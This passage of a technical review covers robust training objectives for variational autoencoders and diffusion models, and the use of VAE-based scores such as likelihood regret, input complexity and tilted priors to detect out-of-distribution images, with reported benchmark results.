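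Takahashi and colleagues trained each model ten times on five datasets and estimated the marginal log-likelihood of test data by importance weighting with 100 draws. Higher values are better:

| Dataset | Features | Gaussian decoder (nats) | Student's t decoder (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email traffic | 3 | −1.2 ± 0.4 | 0.8 ± 0.1 |
| Object images (Aloi) | 27 | 45.4 ± 5.5 | 77.0 ± 0.5 |
| Thyroid | 21 | 15.5 ± 4.4 | 69.5 ± 0.6 |
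| Cancer | 30 | −18.7 ± 3.4 | −18.3 ± 2.6 |
| Satellite | 36 | −1.9 ± 0.4 | −1.8 ± 0.3 |

The t decoder was clearly better on the three datasets where Gaussian training was unstable, and about equal on the other two. On the email data, changing the batch size or learning rate did not eliminate the difference. In a separate test on the email data with uniformly distributed noise points added at ratios of up to 0.5, Gaussian training became less stable as the noise increased, while training with the t decoder stayed stable.

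These results come from small tables of data. Kim and colleagues later found that the same type of model reconstructed photographs of faces less well than a Gaussian VAE did. The t decoder and the β-loss both discount an outlier only while its residual is large. A flexible VAE may learn to reproduce a common type of outlier, such as a letter among digits, which shrinks the residual.

Researchers are still trying other heavy-tailed decoders. *Pareto Variational Autoencoder* (2026) combines a power-law prior and encoder with a choice of decoders, and trains them with the γ-power divergence. According to its abstract, a t decoder worked best for sparse, heavy-tailed data, and a power-law decoder denoised high-dimensional data robustly.

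### Finding targets in sea clutter

Radar reflections from waves, called sea clutter, contain occasional strong spikes that can hide a small boat or look like one. Bai, Tang and Xu (2026), in *Complex VAE with Heavy-Tailed Likelihood for Radar Target Detection in Sea Clutter*, trained a VAE on clutter alone and used a t decoder to keep the spikes from dominating. Each input is a sequence of 16 radar pulses. The decoder treats the sequence as a unit, so a spike in one pulse reduces the weight of all 16. The weight is proportional to

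(ν + 16) / (νσ² + ε²),

where ε² is the total squared error of the sequence. With ν = 3 and σ = 1, a squared error of 16 gives a weight of 1 and a squared error of 160 gives 0.12.

Bai and colleagues use the t distribution only in training, where it gives large errors little influence. The detector scores a sequence by its squared reconstruction error plus a penalty for errors in the signal's amplitude, so large errors, which may indicate a boat, count in full. They set the detection threshold so that 1% of a separate set of clutter sequences would raise a false alarm.

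They tested the detector on a different recording from the same radar, at sea state 3 to 4, and inserted artificial targets. The target signal ranged from 5 decibels weaker than the background to 10 decibels stronger, with 5,000 trials at each level. In their results, the detector had a higher detection rate than two standard matched filters and an earlier type of VAE across this range, while the measured false-alarm rate stayed near 1%. Adding the t decoder to an otherwise similar network improved detection, and the amplitude penalty improved it further. Because they used only one test recording and artificial targets, we don't know how the detector would perform with real boats or in other seas.

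### Giving outliers their own distribution

A more direct method adds a second distribution for the outliers. *Robust Variational Autoencoders for Outlier Detection and Repair of Mixed-Type Data* (Eduardo, Nazábal and colleagues, 2019) does this for tables that contain both numbers and categories. In this model, each cell comes either from the VAE's decoder, with prior probability α, or from a fixed outlier distribution p₀, which is uniform for categories and a broad Gaussian for numbers.

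During training, the model estimates the probability π that each cell is clean. For a fixed encoder and decoder, the best estimate has an exact formula:

π = sigmoid( E[ ln p(x|z) − ln p₀(x) ] + ln( α/(1−α) ) ),

where sigmoid(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) and the average is over codes from the encoder. The cell's gradient then gets the weight π. Suppose the decoder's standard deviation is 0.5, the outlier distribution has a standard deviation of 5, both have mean 0, and α = 0.9. A value one decoder standard deviation from the centre has a weight of 0.98. At three standard deviations the weight is 0.51, and at ten it is practically zero.

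The outlier distribution p₀ also limits the loss for each cell. For a given code z, the loss at the best π is −ln(α p(x|z) + (1−α) p₀(x)). With α = 0.9 and p₀ uniform over ten categories, this is at most ln 100 ≈ 4.6 nats, however low the probability the decoder assigns to the cell's value.

Eduardo and colleagues corrupted between 1% and 50% of the rows in four public datasets, changing a fifth of the cells in each selected row. They tuned the competing methods on a validation set with labelled errors, which their own method did not use. Even so, their method found corrupted cells about as well as the best competitor, a set of separate networks that each predicted one column from all the others. Their method did consistently better than the other competitors, including an ordinary VAE.

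The model can also repair a cell by replacing it with the decoder's most probable value. Averaged over the datasets, its repairs were more accurate than every competitor's at all contamination levels, though they were better for numbers and slightly worse for categories. The results varied little for α between 0.2 and 0.99, although extreme values made repairs less accurate. Eduardo and colleagues contrast α with the β-divergence's parameter, which is harder to interpret and has to be chosen to suit each dataset.

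Estimating π with the exact formula worked better than training a network to predict it. One proposed reason is that a dataset may contain too few outliers to teach a network to tell them from normal data. The paper also argues that outliers are easier to identify during training than afterwards, when the model may have learned to reproduce them.

### What happens to rare but genuine examples?

All these methods depend on how well the current model fits each example, so they treat a rare style of handwriting the same way as a scanning error that fits equally badly. Suppose β = 0.01, most digits have a log loss of 80 nats, and one digit in a hundred has an unusual style with a loss of 180. Each unusual digit gets 37% of the weight of an ordinary one, so together they influence training as if they were one digit in 270. The model then learns the style more slowly, which keeps the loss high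 and the weight low.

If a model rejects rare normal images along with outliers, the harm depends on how it is used. A model that screens brain scans might treat an uncommon but healthy shape as a lesion, and a model that generates images might stop producing unusual ones. A model that rejects rare normal images could also get a very low Robustness score even if it had ignored every corrupted image during training, because the score depends almost entirely on the least probable test images. Akrami and colleagues did not measure whether the normal images that their model rejected at high β were the rare ones.

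An explicit outlier model has the practical advantage of assigning a probability π to each cell, so a person can review the cells with the lowest values and restore any that are genuine. A user of the β-loss could also rank images by weight, but would learn only which images to check, not which parts of them.

### Robust training of diffusion models

By 2026, researchers were applying the same idea to diffusion models, which generate images by starting with random noise and removing a little at each of many steps. During training, the program adds noise to an image, and a network predicts what it added. The usual loss m is a weighted squared error of this prediction. Li and Dong (2026), in *Robust Diffusion Models via Divergence-Induced Weighted Denoising*, replace it with a loss that levels off for large errors. Their simplest version comes from the Hellinger distance, another measure of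 the difference between two distributions:

h(m) = 4(1 − e^(−m/4))

Its gradient has the weight e^(−m/4). This is the same curve as the robust VAE's Gaussian loss with β = 1/4, apart from constants. The weight applies to each denoising step separately, so the same image can count fully at one step and very little at another. A second version, based on the negative exponential divergence (NED), suppresses very large errors slightly more.

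Li and Dong trained a small diffusion model on CIFAR-10 after corrupting up to 30% of the images with noisy patches, blur, black and white specks, or changes in contrast. They compared generated images with clean test images by FID, for which lower is better. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over three random seeds:

| Corrupted images | Standard loss | Hellinger | NED |
|---|---|---|---|
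| 0% | 35.4 ± 12.3 | 31.8 ± 1.7 | 32.4 ± 2.4 |
| 10% | 48.8 ± 11.0 | 40.5 ± 5.7 | 39.8 ± 3.8 |
| 20% | 67.7 ± 32.6 | 66.5 ± 27.9 | 62.2 ± 18.3 |
| 30% | 93.0 ± 29.6 | 91.9 ± 33.4 | 77.5 ± 19.7 |

NED had a lower average than the standard loss at every contamination level, but the differences were smaller than the variation between seeds. At 30% contamination, the Hellinger loss hardly improved the average. On CIFAR-100 at the same level, NED reduced the FID from 98.0 to 75.3.

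Li and Dong also compared their losses with two common robust losses, using one seed. At 30% contamination, the Hellinger loss scored 56.2 and NED 55.1, against 94.0 for the Huber loss, which grows linearly for large errors, and 90.5 for a capped squared error. This seed seems to have been unusually good for the Hellinger loss, which averaged 91.9 over three runs. If this run was one of the three, the other two averaged about 110. Li and Dong did not tune the Huber and capped losses and acknowledge that tuning might narrow the gap.

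The new losses added less than 1% to the computing time and did not worsen the average FID on clean data. But FID compares whole collections of images, so a model could lose a few rare kinds of image with little change in its score. Li and Dong warn that strong down-weighting may discard useful information when the data are clean or only mildly contaminated, and early in training, when even good images produce large errors.

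## Can a variational autoencoder tell that an input is out of distribution?

In experiments, a VAE's likelihood often fails to identify out-of-distribution inputs, sometimes including images that no person would confuse with the training set. A system that refuses to act only on inputs below a likelihood threshold can therefore miss inputs it should reject. Other scores computed from a VAE do much better on those images but fail on different ones. Modifying the training objective can also help, but using a heavier-tailed distribution alone usually won't, because detection depends on how the scores rank the inputs.

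### High likelihoods for foreign images

Nalisnick and colleagues tested VAEs on two pairs of datasets in 2018. Their histograms showed that VAEs trained on CIFAR-10 photographs tended to give higher likelihoods to SVHN house numbers than to the photographs, and that VAEs trained on Fashion-MNIST clothing tended to give higher likelihoods to MNIST digits than to the clothing. Both results contradicted the common view that a model of the training data would recognise unfamiliar inputs.

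Other researchers later measured the size of the effect. Xiao and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.165 for a VAE trained on clothing images and tested on detecting digits. Floto, Kremer and Nica (2021), in *The Exponentially Tilted Gaussian Prior for Variational Autoencoders*, found 0.375 for the same two datasets, so the result depends on the details of the VAE. Their VAE trained on CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of 0.209 for house numbers and 0.0 for MNIST digits, which means that practically every digit had a higher likelihood than every CIFAR-10 photograph.

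An inaccurate ELBO cannot be the whole explanation, because Nalisnick and colleagues found the same problem in Glow, a model that computes its likelihoods exactly. After Glow was trained on CIFAR-10, encoding new CIFAR-10 photographs took an average of 3.46 bits per pixel value, while encoding house numbers took 2.39. Over the 3,072 values in an image, the difference is about 3,300 bits, or 2,300 nats. Images of a single flat colour took 0.59 bits per value. The problem was present throughout training, and averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained models hardly changed it. However, a Glow model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 photographs higher likelihoods than house numbers.

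CIFAR-10 and SVHN have since become a standard test pair. *The SVHN Dataset Is Deceptive for Probabilistic Generative Models* (2023) reports that SVHN has a distribution mismatch, so likelihoods measured on it need some caution.

### Why an unfamiliar image can have a high likelihood

One explanation is that, in many dimensions, the point of highest density looks nothing like a typical sample. A standard Gaussian with 784 coordinates peaks at the origin, but the squared distance of a random draw from the origin averages 784, with a standard deviation of about 40. The log-density falls by half the squared distance, so it averages 392 nats lower at a random draw than at the origin, with a standard deviation of about 20. If the coordinates were pixels and the origin were mid-grey, a flat grey image would have the highest density, yet the model would almost never generate one.

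This suggests flagging images with unusually high or low likelihoods. Such a test should work for digits when the model was trained on CIFAR-10, because the two sets of likelihoods hardly overlap. It should work less well when the model was trained on clothing, where an AUROC of 0.375 suggests considerable overlap. A later test by Nalisnick and colleagues compares batches of images with the training data. According to Floto and colleagues, it needs at least two images per batch, and foreign images must not share a batch with normal ones, which is impractical in many applications.

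For house numbers, Nalisnick and colleagues point to contrast. SVHN images have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 photographs but vary less. Suppose a very simple model treats each pixel value as an independent Gaussian, with a variance v fitted to CIFAR-10. For other images with the same mean but variance w, the expected log-likelihood per value is

−½ ln(2πv) − w/(2v),

which rises as w falls. From the published variances, w/v is about 0.80, 0.89 and 0.79 for the three colour channels. Over a whole image, the simple model would therefore favour house numbers by an average of about 267 nats. Nalisnick and colleagues derive a similar result for a simplified version of Glow. They also show that moving pixel values towards mid-grey raises the likelihood of both house numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs.

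Image complexity also matters because much of an image's likelihood comes from local regularities found in nearly all images, such as neighbouring pixels having similar colours. A plain digit on a black background follows these regularities almost everywhere, while a photograph of a dog in grass often breaks them. A model can therefore predict the digit's pixels more easily, even if it was not trained on digits.

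The high likelihoods may also result from estimation errors in the fitted model. *Optimizing Latent Dimension Allocation in Hierarchical VAEs* (Williamson, Ji and Dwyer, 2025) cites earlier work by Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath for this explanation. If no house number could ever occur among the photographs, a perfect model of the photographs would give house numbers no probability, however simple they were. This explanation is compatible with the others because ordinary training only slightly penalises probability placed where there are no data, and low contrast and simplicity help determine which out-of-distribution images receive it.

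Even a perfect density would not always be the best detector. In *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) point out that densities depend on the choice of coordinates. If a change of coordinates stretches the region around one point tenfold, the density there falls to a tenth, and the point may drop below others when ranked by density. The best possible score is the ratio of the foreign density to the training density. Järve and colleagues prove that ranking by the training density alone is equally good when foreign inputs are spread evenly over the space, but there is no general reason to expect foreign images to be spread evenly over pixel space. They also cite a proof that no method can learn to detect every kind of foreign input from normal data alone.

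### Scores computed from an ordinary VAE

The simplest alternative to the likelihood is reconstruction error, the squared distance ‖x − x̂‖² between an image and its reconstruction. It works if the decoder cannot produce anything like the input, but fails if the decoder has learned general features, such as edges and smooth areas, that are enough to reconstruct out-of-distribution images too. It also misses images that the model reconstructs well from very improbable codes.

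Xiao and colleagues designed likelihood regret specifically for VAEs. It measures how much better the model could explain an image if the encoder had prepared for that image in particular:

1. Compute the ELBO of the image with the trained encoder.
2. Keep the decoder fixed and adjust the encoder's output for this one image until the ELBO stops rising.
3. Subtract the original ELBO from the improved one. A large difference suggests a foreign image.

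The three-pixel toy model shows why the regret can separate two images that the likelihood cannot. For the image (1, 0, 1), the encoder returned μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, and the ELBO was −1.48. The best Gaussian code would have given −1.45, so the regret is only 0.03. The image (0, 1, 0) has exactly the same marginal likelihood, 0.290, but needs a negative code. If the encoder has never received this image and again returns μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, the ELBO is −6.23. The best code would again give −1.45, so the regret is 4.8.

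Regret therefore measures the encoder's mistakes, so it is small for any out-of-distribution image that the encoder handles well. It is also slow because it requires a separate optimisation for every image. Floto and colleagues processed only 2.5 images per second with it on a fast graphics card.

The input-complexity score corrects for the high likelihoods that generative models can give simple images. It is the number of bits the model needs to encode an image minus the number an ordinary compression program needs, and a higher score suggests that the image is out of distribution. For example, a photograph might need 10,000 bits from the model and 9,000 from the compressor, giving a score of 1,000. An image of a house number might need 7,500 and 5,500, giving 2,000. The house number has the higher likelihood because the model encodes it in fewer bits, but its score is also higher, which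 suggests that it is more likely to be out of distribution.

Another approach trains a second model on deliberately perturbed images, so that it learns mainly the background and local texture. The score is the ratio of the two models' likelihoods, which should cancel the features that all images share. Floto and colleagues compared these scores on the same datasets. KMNIST contains handwritten Japanese characters, LSUN contains photographs of scenes, and flat images have the same value in every pixel. The last column is for their own modified VAE, which has a different prior. All values are AUROCs:

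| Learned → foreign images | Likelihood | Complexity (PNG) | Background ratio | Regret | Tilted prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing → MNIST digits | 0.375 | 0.993 | 0.965 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Clothing → KMNIST | 0.765 | 0.863 | 0.960 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Clothing → flat images | 0.975 | 1.000 | 0.980 | 0.999 | 0.798 |
| CIFAR-10 → MNIST digits | 0.000 | 0.976 | 0.032 | 0.986 | 0.797 |
| CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 0.209 | 0.938 | 0.732 | 0.912 | 0.143 |
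| CIFAR-10 → LSUN | 0.833 | 0.348 | 0.508 | 0.606 | 0.933 |
| CIFAR-10 → CelebA | 0.676 | 0.310 | 0.404 | 0.738 | 0.877 |
| CIFAR-10 → random noise | 1.000 | 0.042 | 0.851 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 → flat images | 0.015 | 1.000 | 0.902 | 0.974 | 0.000 |

No score does well in every row. The complexity correction fixes the failures on simple images but fails on random noise. PNG can hardly compress noise, so the correction subtracts many bits, which outweighs the noise's low likelihood. The corrected score also depends on the compressor. With JPEG2000 instead of PNG, the results were almost the same as for the uncorrected likelihood, including 0.0 for MNIST digits and 0.215 for house numbers.

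Regret's worst result, 0.606 for LSUN, is better than the worst result of any other method in the table. However, the table may not represent the original method exactly, because Floto and colleagues adjusted all the model's parameters, including the decoder's, for 100 steps on each image. Adjusting the decoder may also help the model reproduce normal images, which could make them harder to tell apart from out-of-distribution ones.

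The background ratio is sensitive to how experimenters perturb the images. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (2021) tested four kinds of perturbation with models trained on CIFAR-10. For SVHN house numbers at normal brightness, the AUROC was between 0.913 and 0.947 with three of them but only 0.050 with the fourth, a random perturbation. With one perturbation that gave 0.947, darkening the SVHN images to a fifth of their brightness raised the AUROC to 0.995, and brightening them by 80% lowered it to 0.312. A user who does not know which out-of-distribution inputs to expect would have no obvious way to choose the perturbation.

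### How the encoder copes with incomplete images

An encoder's mistakes can affect any of these scores, since each is computed from its codes. In *Tractable Representation Learning with Probabilistic Circuits*, Braun, Sidheekh and colleagues (2025) tested how encoders cope with missing pixels. They replaced the VAE's encoder with a probabilistic circuit, a network that can compute exact probabilities even when part of its input is missing. Both models used the same neural decoder architecture.

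The two models reconstructed images about equally well when few pixels were missing. The VAE's reconstructions deteriorated quickly as the share of missing pixels rose towards 95%, while the circuit's remained recognisable for much longer. Braun and colleagues attribute the difference to the encoder, although the training losses also differed. The circuit's codes were competitive with those of neural autoencoders for tasks such as classification.

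These reconstruction tests used incomplete versions of familiar images, so they measure robustness to damage. The paper describes out-of-distribution detection as a promising direction for the method. Better handling of damaged images could help a detector avoid false alarms, but an encoder that also finds good codes for unfamiliar images would reduce the regret that another detector relies on.

### Likelihood ratios in hierarchical VAEs

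A hierarchical VAE has several layers of latent variables. The lowest layer, z₁, describes fine detail such as edges and textures, and the highest, say z₃, describes the image as a whole. Havtorn and colleagues, whose method Williamson and colleagues build on, use this division to detect images that the model can reproduce only by copying their details:

1. Compute the ordinary ELBO, L, with the encoder supplying the codes in every layer.
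2. Compute a second bound, L^{>k}, in which the encoder supplies only the codes above layer k. The model generates the lower ones from them, as it would for a new image.
3. Use L − L^{>k} as the score. A large value suggests a foreign image.

Suppose the model has learned clothing. For a shirt, the highest codes can specify the general shape and the model can fill in plausible details, so replacing the lower codes might lower the bound by 30 nats. For a digit, the detailed codes can describe the strokes, but the highest codes can only specify something like a garment. Replacing the lower codes might then lower the bound by 150 nats. (One passage by Williamson and colleagues exchanges the roles of the higher and lower layers, but the caption to their sample reconstructions agrees with the version above.)

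The score depends heavily on how many coordinates each layer has. Williamson and colleagues varied this while keeping the total nearly constant, at 32 for greyscale images and between 224 and 234 for colour photographs. They trained each model several times, and the table gives the average AUROC for a selection of their models, with standard deviations where these are large:

| Learned → foreign images | Coordinates in z₁, z₂, z₃ | AUROC |
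|---|---|---|
| Clothing → MNIST digits | 14, 10, 8 | 0.948 |
| Clothing → MNIST digits | 8, 16, 8 | 0.917 |
| Clothing → MNIST digits | 28, 3, 1 | 0.715 |
| Clothing → MNIST digits | 13, 6, 13 | 0.569 ± 0.330 |
| CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 170, 43, 11 | 0.880 ± 0.059 |
| CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 128, 64, 32 | 0.873 ± 0.127 |
| CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 70, 77, 77 | 0.682 ± 0.322 |
| CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 56, 80, 98 | 0.263 ± 0.013 |

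A poor choice of layer sizes can therefore make the detector worse than guessing, and with some choices the results vary widely between training runs. Williamson and colleagues recommend shrinking each layer by a constant ratio. The best ratio was 0.75 for clothing, 0.5 for MNIST digits and 0.25 for CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, the ratio of 0.25 improved on the earlier standard of 0.5 by only 0.007 for SVHN, far less than the standard deviations. The gain for CelebA was larger, from 0.931 to 0.965.

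They chose the ratios by testing on the foreign datasets themselves. For each training set, the same ratio was best for nearly all of its foreign datasets, which suggests it might also suit others. A user without foreign examples would still have to guess the ratio. The amount of information in the highest layer is an unreliable guide to the best ratio, because it kept rising with the ratio after detection had started to get worse. Searching is also slow, since training a single model on colour photographs took more than 200 hours on one graphics card.

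### Using class labels and pretrained features

Labels can help a VAE learn which features matter. In *Enclosing Prototypical Variational Autoencoder for Explainable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Orglmeister, Bochinski and colleagues (2025) trained a VAE with one learned point in latent space, or prototype, for each class. The model classifies an image by its nearest prototype. The training loss keeps codes in a region around the right prototype but does little to pull them closer once they are inside, because the model couldn't reconstruct images accurately if their codes all collapsed onto one point.

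The detector combines two scores. One is the distance from the image's code to the prototype of the predicted class, divided by the total distance to all the prototypes. The other is LPIPS, the perceptual difference between the image and its reconstruction. The detector rescales both scores using normal validation images and takes the larger one, so an image passes only if its code lies close to a prototype and the decoder reproduces it well.

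Orglmeister and colleagues used a standard benchmark that divides foreign datasets into near ones, which resemble the training images, and far ones, which do not. The table compares their AUROCs with those of a nearest-neighbour detector, which takes an image's features from a trained classifier and measures how far they lie from the features of the training images:

| Training set | Prototype VAE, near | Prototype VAE, far | Nearest neighbour, near | Nearest neighbour, far |
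|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.965 | 0.967 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.800 | 0.906 | 0.905 | 0.928 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.653 | 0.742 | 0.799 | 0.822 |
| ImageNet | 0.696 | 0.801 | 0.808 | 0.980 |

The VAE was better on digits and worse on the other datasets. Orglmeister and colleagues attribute the worse results to the greater variety and resolution of those datasets, and to using the same latent space for both classification and detection. On CIFAR-100, the VAE classified only 48.8% of normal images correctly, compared with 77.1% for the classifier used by the nearest-neighbour detector.

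It did much better on images from a camera on a commuter train, with an AUROC of 0.888, among the best of the methods tested. An automatic system had proposed objects in these images that might be trains or people, and the out-of-distribution inputs were 5,001 proposals that were neither. The camera always has a similar view, so the images resemble one another closely, which makes the normal data easier to model.

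Järve and colleagues estimated the density of image features rather than pixels. They extracted the features with an already trained image classifier, then trained a diffusion model to estimate their density. With CIFAR-10 as the training set, the AUROC was 0.873 on near datasets, 0.917 on far ones and 0.933 on SVHN. This suggests that poor results such as the pixel-based VAE's 0.209 on SVHN come at least partly from modeling pixels, though the type of model and the use of labels also differed.

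The same approach did badly on ImageNet-200, a set of photographs in 200 classes, scoring 0.522 on near datasets and 0.638 on far ones. A plain Gaussian fitted to the same features scored 0.709 and 0.772, so the features contained useful information that the diffusion model missed. Järve and colleagues suspect the model was too small or needed longer training.

A detector with a high AUROC can still make many errors. A variant of the CIFAR-10 experiment had an AUROC of 0.894 on near datasets, but its false-positive rate was 40% at the threshold that gave a true-positive rate of 95%.

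### A heavier tail does not change the ranking

The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. As Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025) explain in *Machine Learning*, a transformation that preserves this order leaves the trade-off between true and false alarms unchanged. Compare a standard Gaussian with a Student's t distribution that has ten degrees of freedom and the same centre and scale. The table gives the negative log-density in nats, so higher values are less probable:

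| Distance from the centre | Gaussian | Student's t |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| 6 | 18.9 | 9.3 |

The input at a distance of 6 is far less improbable under the t distribution than under the Gaussian, but both distributions rank the three inputs in the same order. For any threshold in the Gaussian column, a threshold in the t column flags the same inputs. Replacing the Gaussian with a t distribution therefore cannot change the AUROC if everything else stays the same. The right threshold does change, and an engineer who kept the old one would miss out-of-distribution inputs.

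The argument also applies to the joint density of an image and its code in the t³-VAE of Kim and colleagues. This density depends only on ‖z‖² + ‖x − μ_θ(z)‖²/σ², as does the joint density in a Gaussian VAE. If the two models had the same networks, the same σ and the same code for each image, both densities would rank the images identically.

The ranking can change if a model multiplies separate one-dimensional t distributions, because the product's density contours have a different shape from a Gaussian's. In two dimensions, a Gaussian makes the point (0, 4.5) less probable than (3, 3), which is closer to the origin. A product of two t distributions with ten degrees of freedom makes (3, 3) less probable, because two moderately extreme coordinates lower its density more than one very extreme coordinate does.

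A heavier-tailed prior can also change how inputs rank if the score adds the prior's term to a separate reconstruction loss. Suppose one image has a reconstruction loss of 80 nats and a code at distance 6 from the prior's center, and another has a loss of 90 nats and a code at distance 1. With a Gaussian prior, the totals are 98.9 and 91.4, so the image with the distant code looks more suspicious. With the t prior, the totals are 89.3 and 91.5, so the other image does. If distant codes are a sign of out-of-distribution inputs, the heavier tail makes this detector worse.

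Apart from such changes in shape or balance, a new objective can affect the AUROC only by changing what the networks learn. An encoder that produces more precise codes may let the decoder reproduce foreign images as well as normal ones. A loss that pushes the codes of normal images into a narrower region may leave those of foreign images outside it.

### A prior concentrated on a sphere

Floto and colleagues tested a change of shape directly. Their "tilted" prior multiplies the standard Gaussian density by e^(τ‖z‖), which gives

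p(z) ∝ exp( −½(‖z‖ − τ)² ).

The tilted prior's density is highest on a sphere of radius τ and falls off inside and outside it. A standard Gaussian prior draws all codes towards a single point, but the tilted prior lets them spread over the sphere. The encoder sets only the centre μ of each code and always adds noise with a standard deviation of 1.

Training replaces the KL term with a simple upper bound, which is ½(‖μ‖ − r)² apart from a constant. Here r is the length of μ that minimises the KL divergence. With τ = 30 and ten coordinates, r is 29.85, and the KL term is at least 21 nats for any image because no Gaussian can match a spherical shell. This is why the ordinary VAE always had the higher ELBO, although the tilted one reconstructed images more accurately.

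To detect foreign images, Floto and colleagues use the score

‖x − x̂‖ + ½(‖z‖ − r)².

The tilted VAE needs only one pass through the encoder and decoder to score an image, and it scored about 32,000 images per second. When it was trained on images of clothing, detection improved rapidly as the tilt parameter τ increased. It was best or tied for best in 6 of 13 tests, while the complexity score with PNG was best in 4.

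When trained on CIFAR-10, however, the tilted VAE did badly on simpler images. It scored 0.143 on house numbers, below the ordinary VAE's 0.209, and 0.0 on flat images. Floto and colleagues note that their method fails when foreign images are much simpler than the training images. Under the formula, a flat image whose code lay near the origin would have a large penalty for its distance from the sphere, about 263 for these settings. Since the flat images scored below practically every photograph, their codes were probably close to the sphere, so their very small reconstruction errors decided the result.

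Some of the tilted VAE's gains may come from its reconstruction loss rather than its prior. It used squared error, while the models for the other scores treated each pixel value as one of many categories. In a separate test on clothing, Floto and colleagues used squared error with both priors, and the tilted prior again did better once τ was large enough. The CIFAR-10 results don't separate the effect of the prior from that of the reconstruction loss.

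### Evidence for the other objectives

The closest test of a Student's t decoder is the radar detector of Bai and colleagues, where the t distribution affected only training but still improved the detection of artificial targets.

Akrami and colleagues showed that their β-divergence VAE can detect outliers of kinds already mixed into its training set. This differs from recognising a new kind of input, because the loss works by stopping the model from learning the outliers in the training data. A clean training set would contain no outliers to reject, so any benefit would have to come from a side effect, such as a more constrained latent space.

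The original experiments on the coupled VAE, the coupled free energy and the t³-VAE did not test detection on a foreign dataset. The coupled VAE's better likelihoods for corrupted digits do not show that it can detect foreign inputs, since detection requires normal and foreign inputs to score differently. Senellart and colleagues found a link between a more constrained latent space and better anomaly detection, but the coupled VAE and the t³-VAE both appear to constrain the latent space less. If the same relationship holds for foreign datasets, these two models would be worse detectors than an ordinary VAE.
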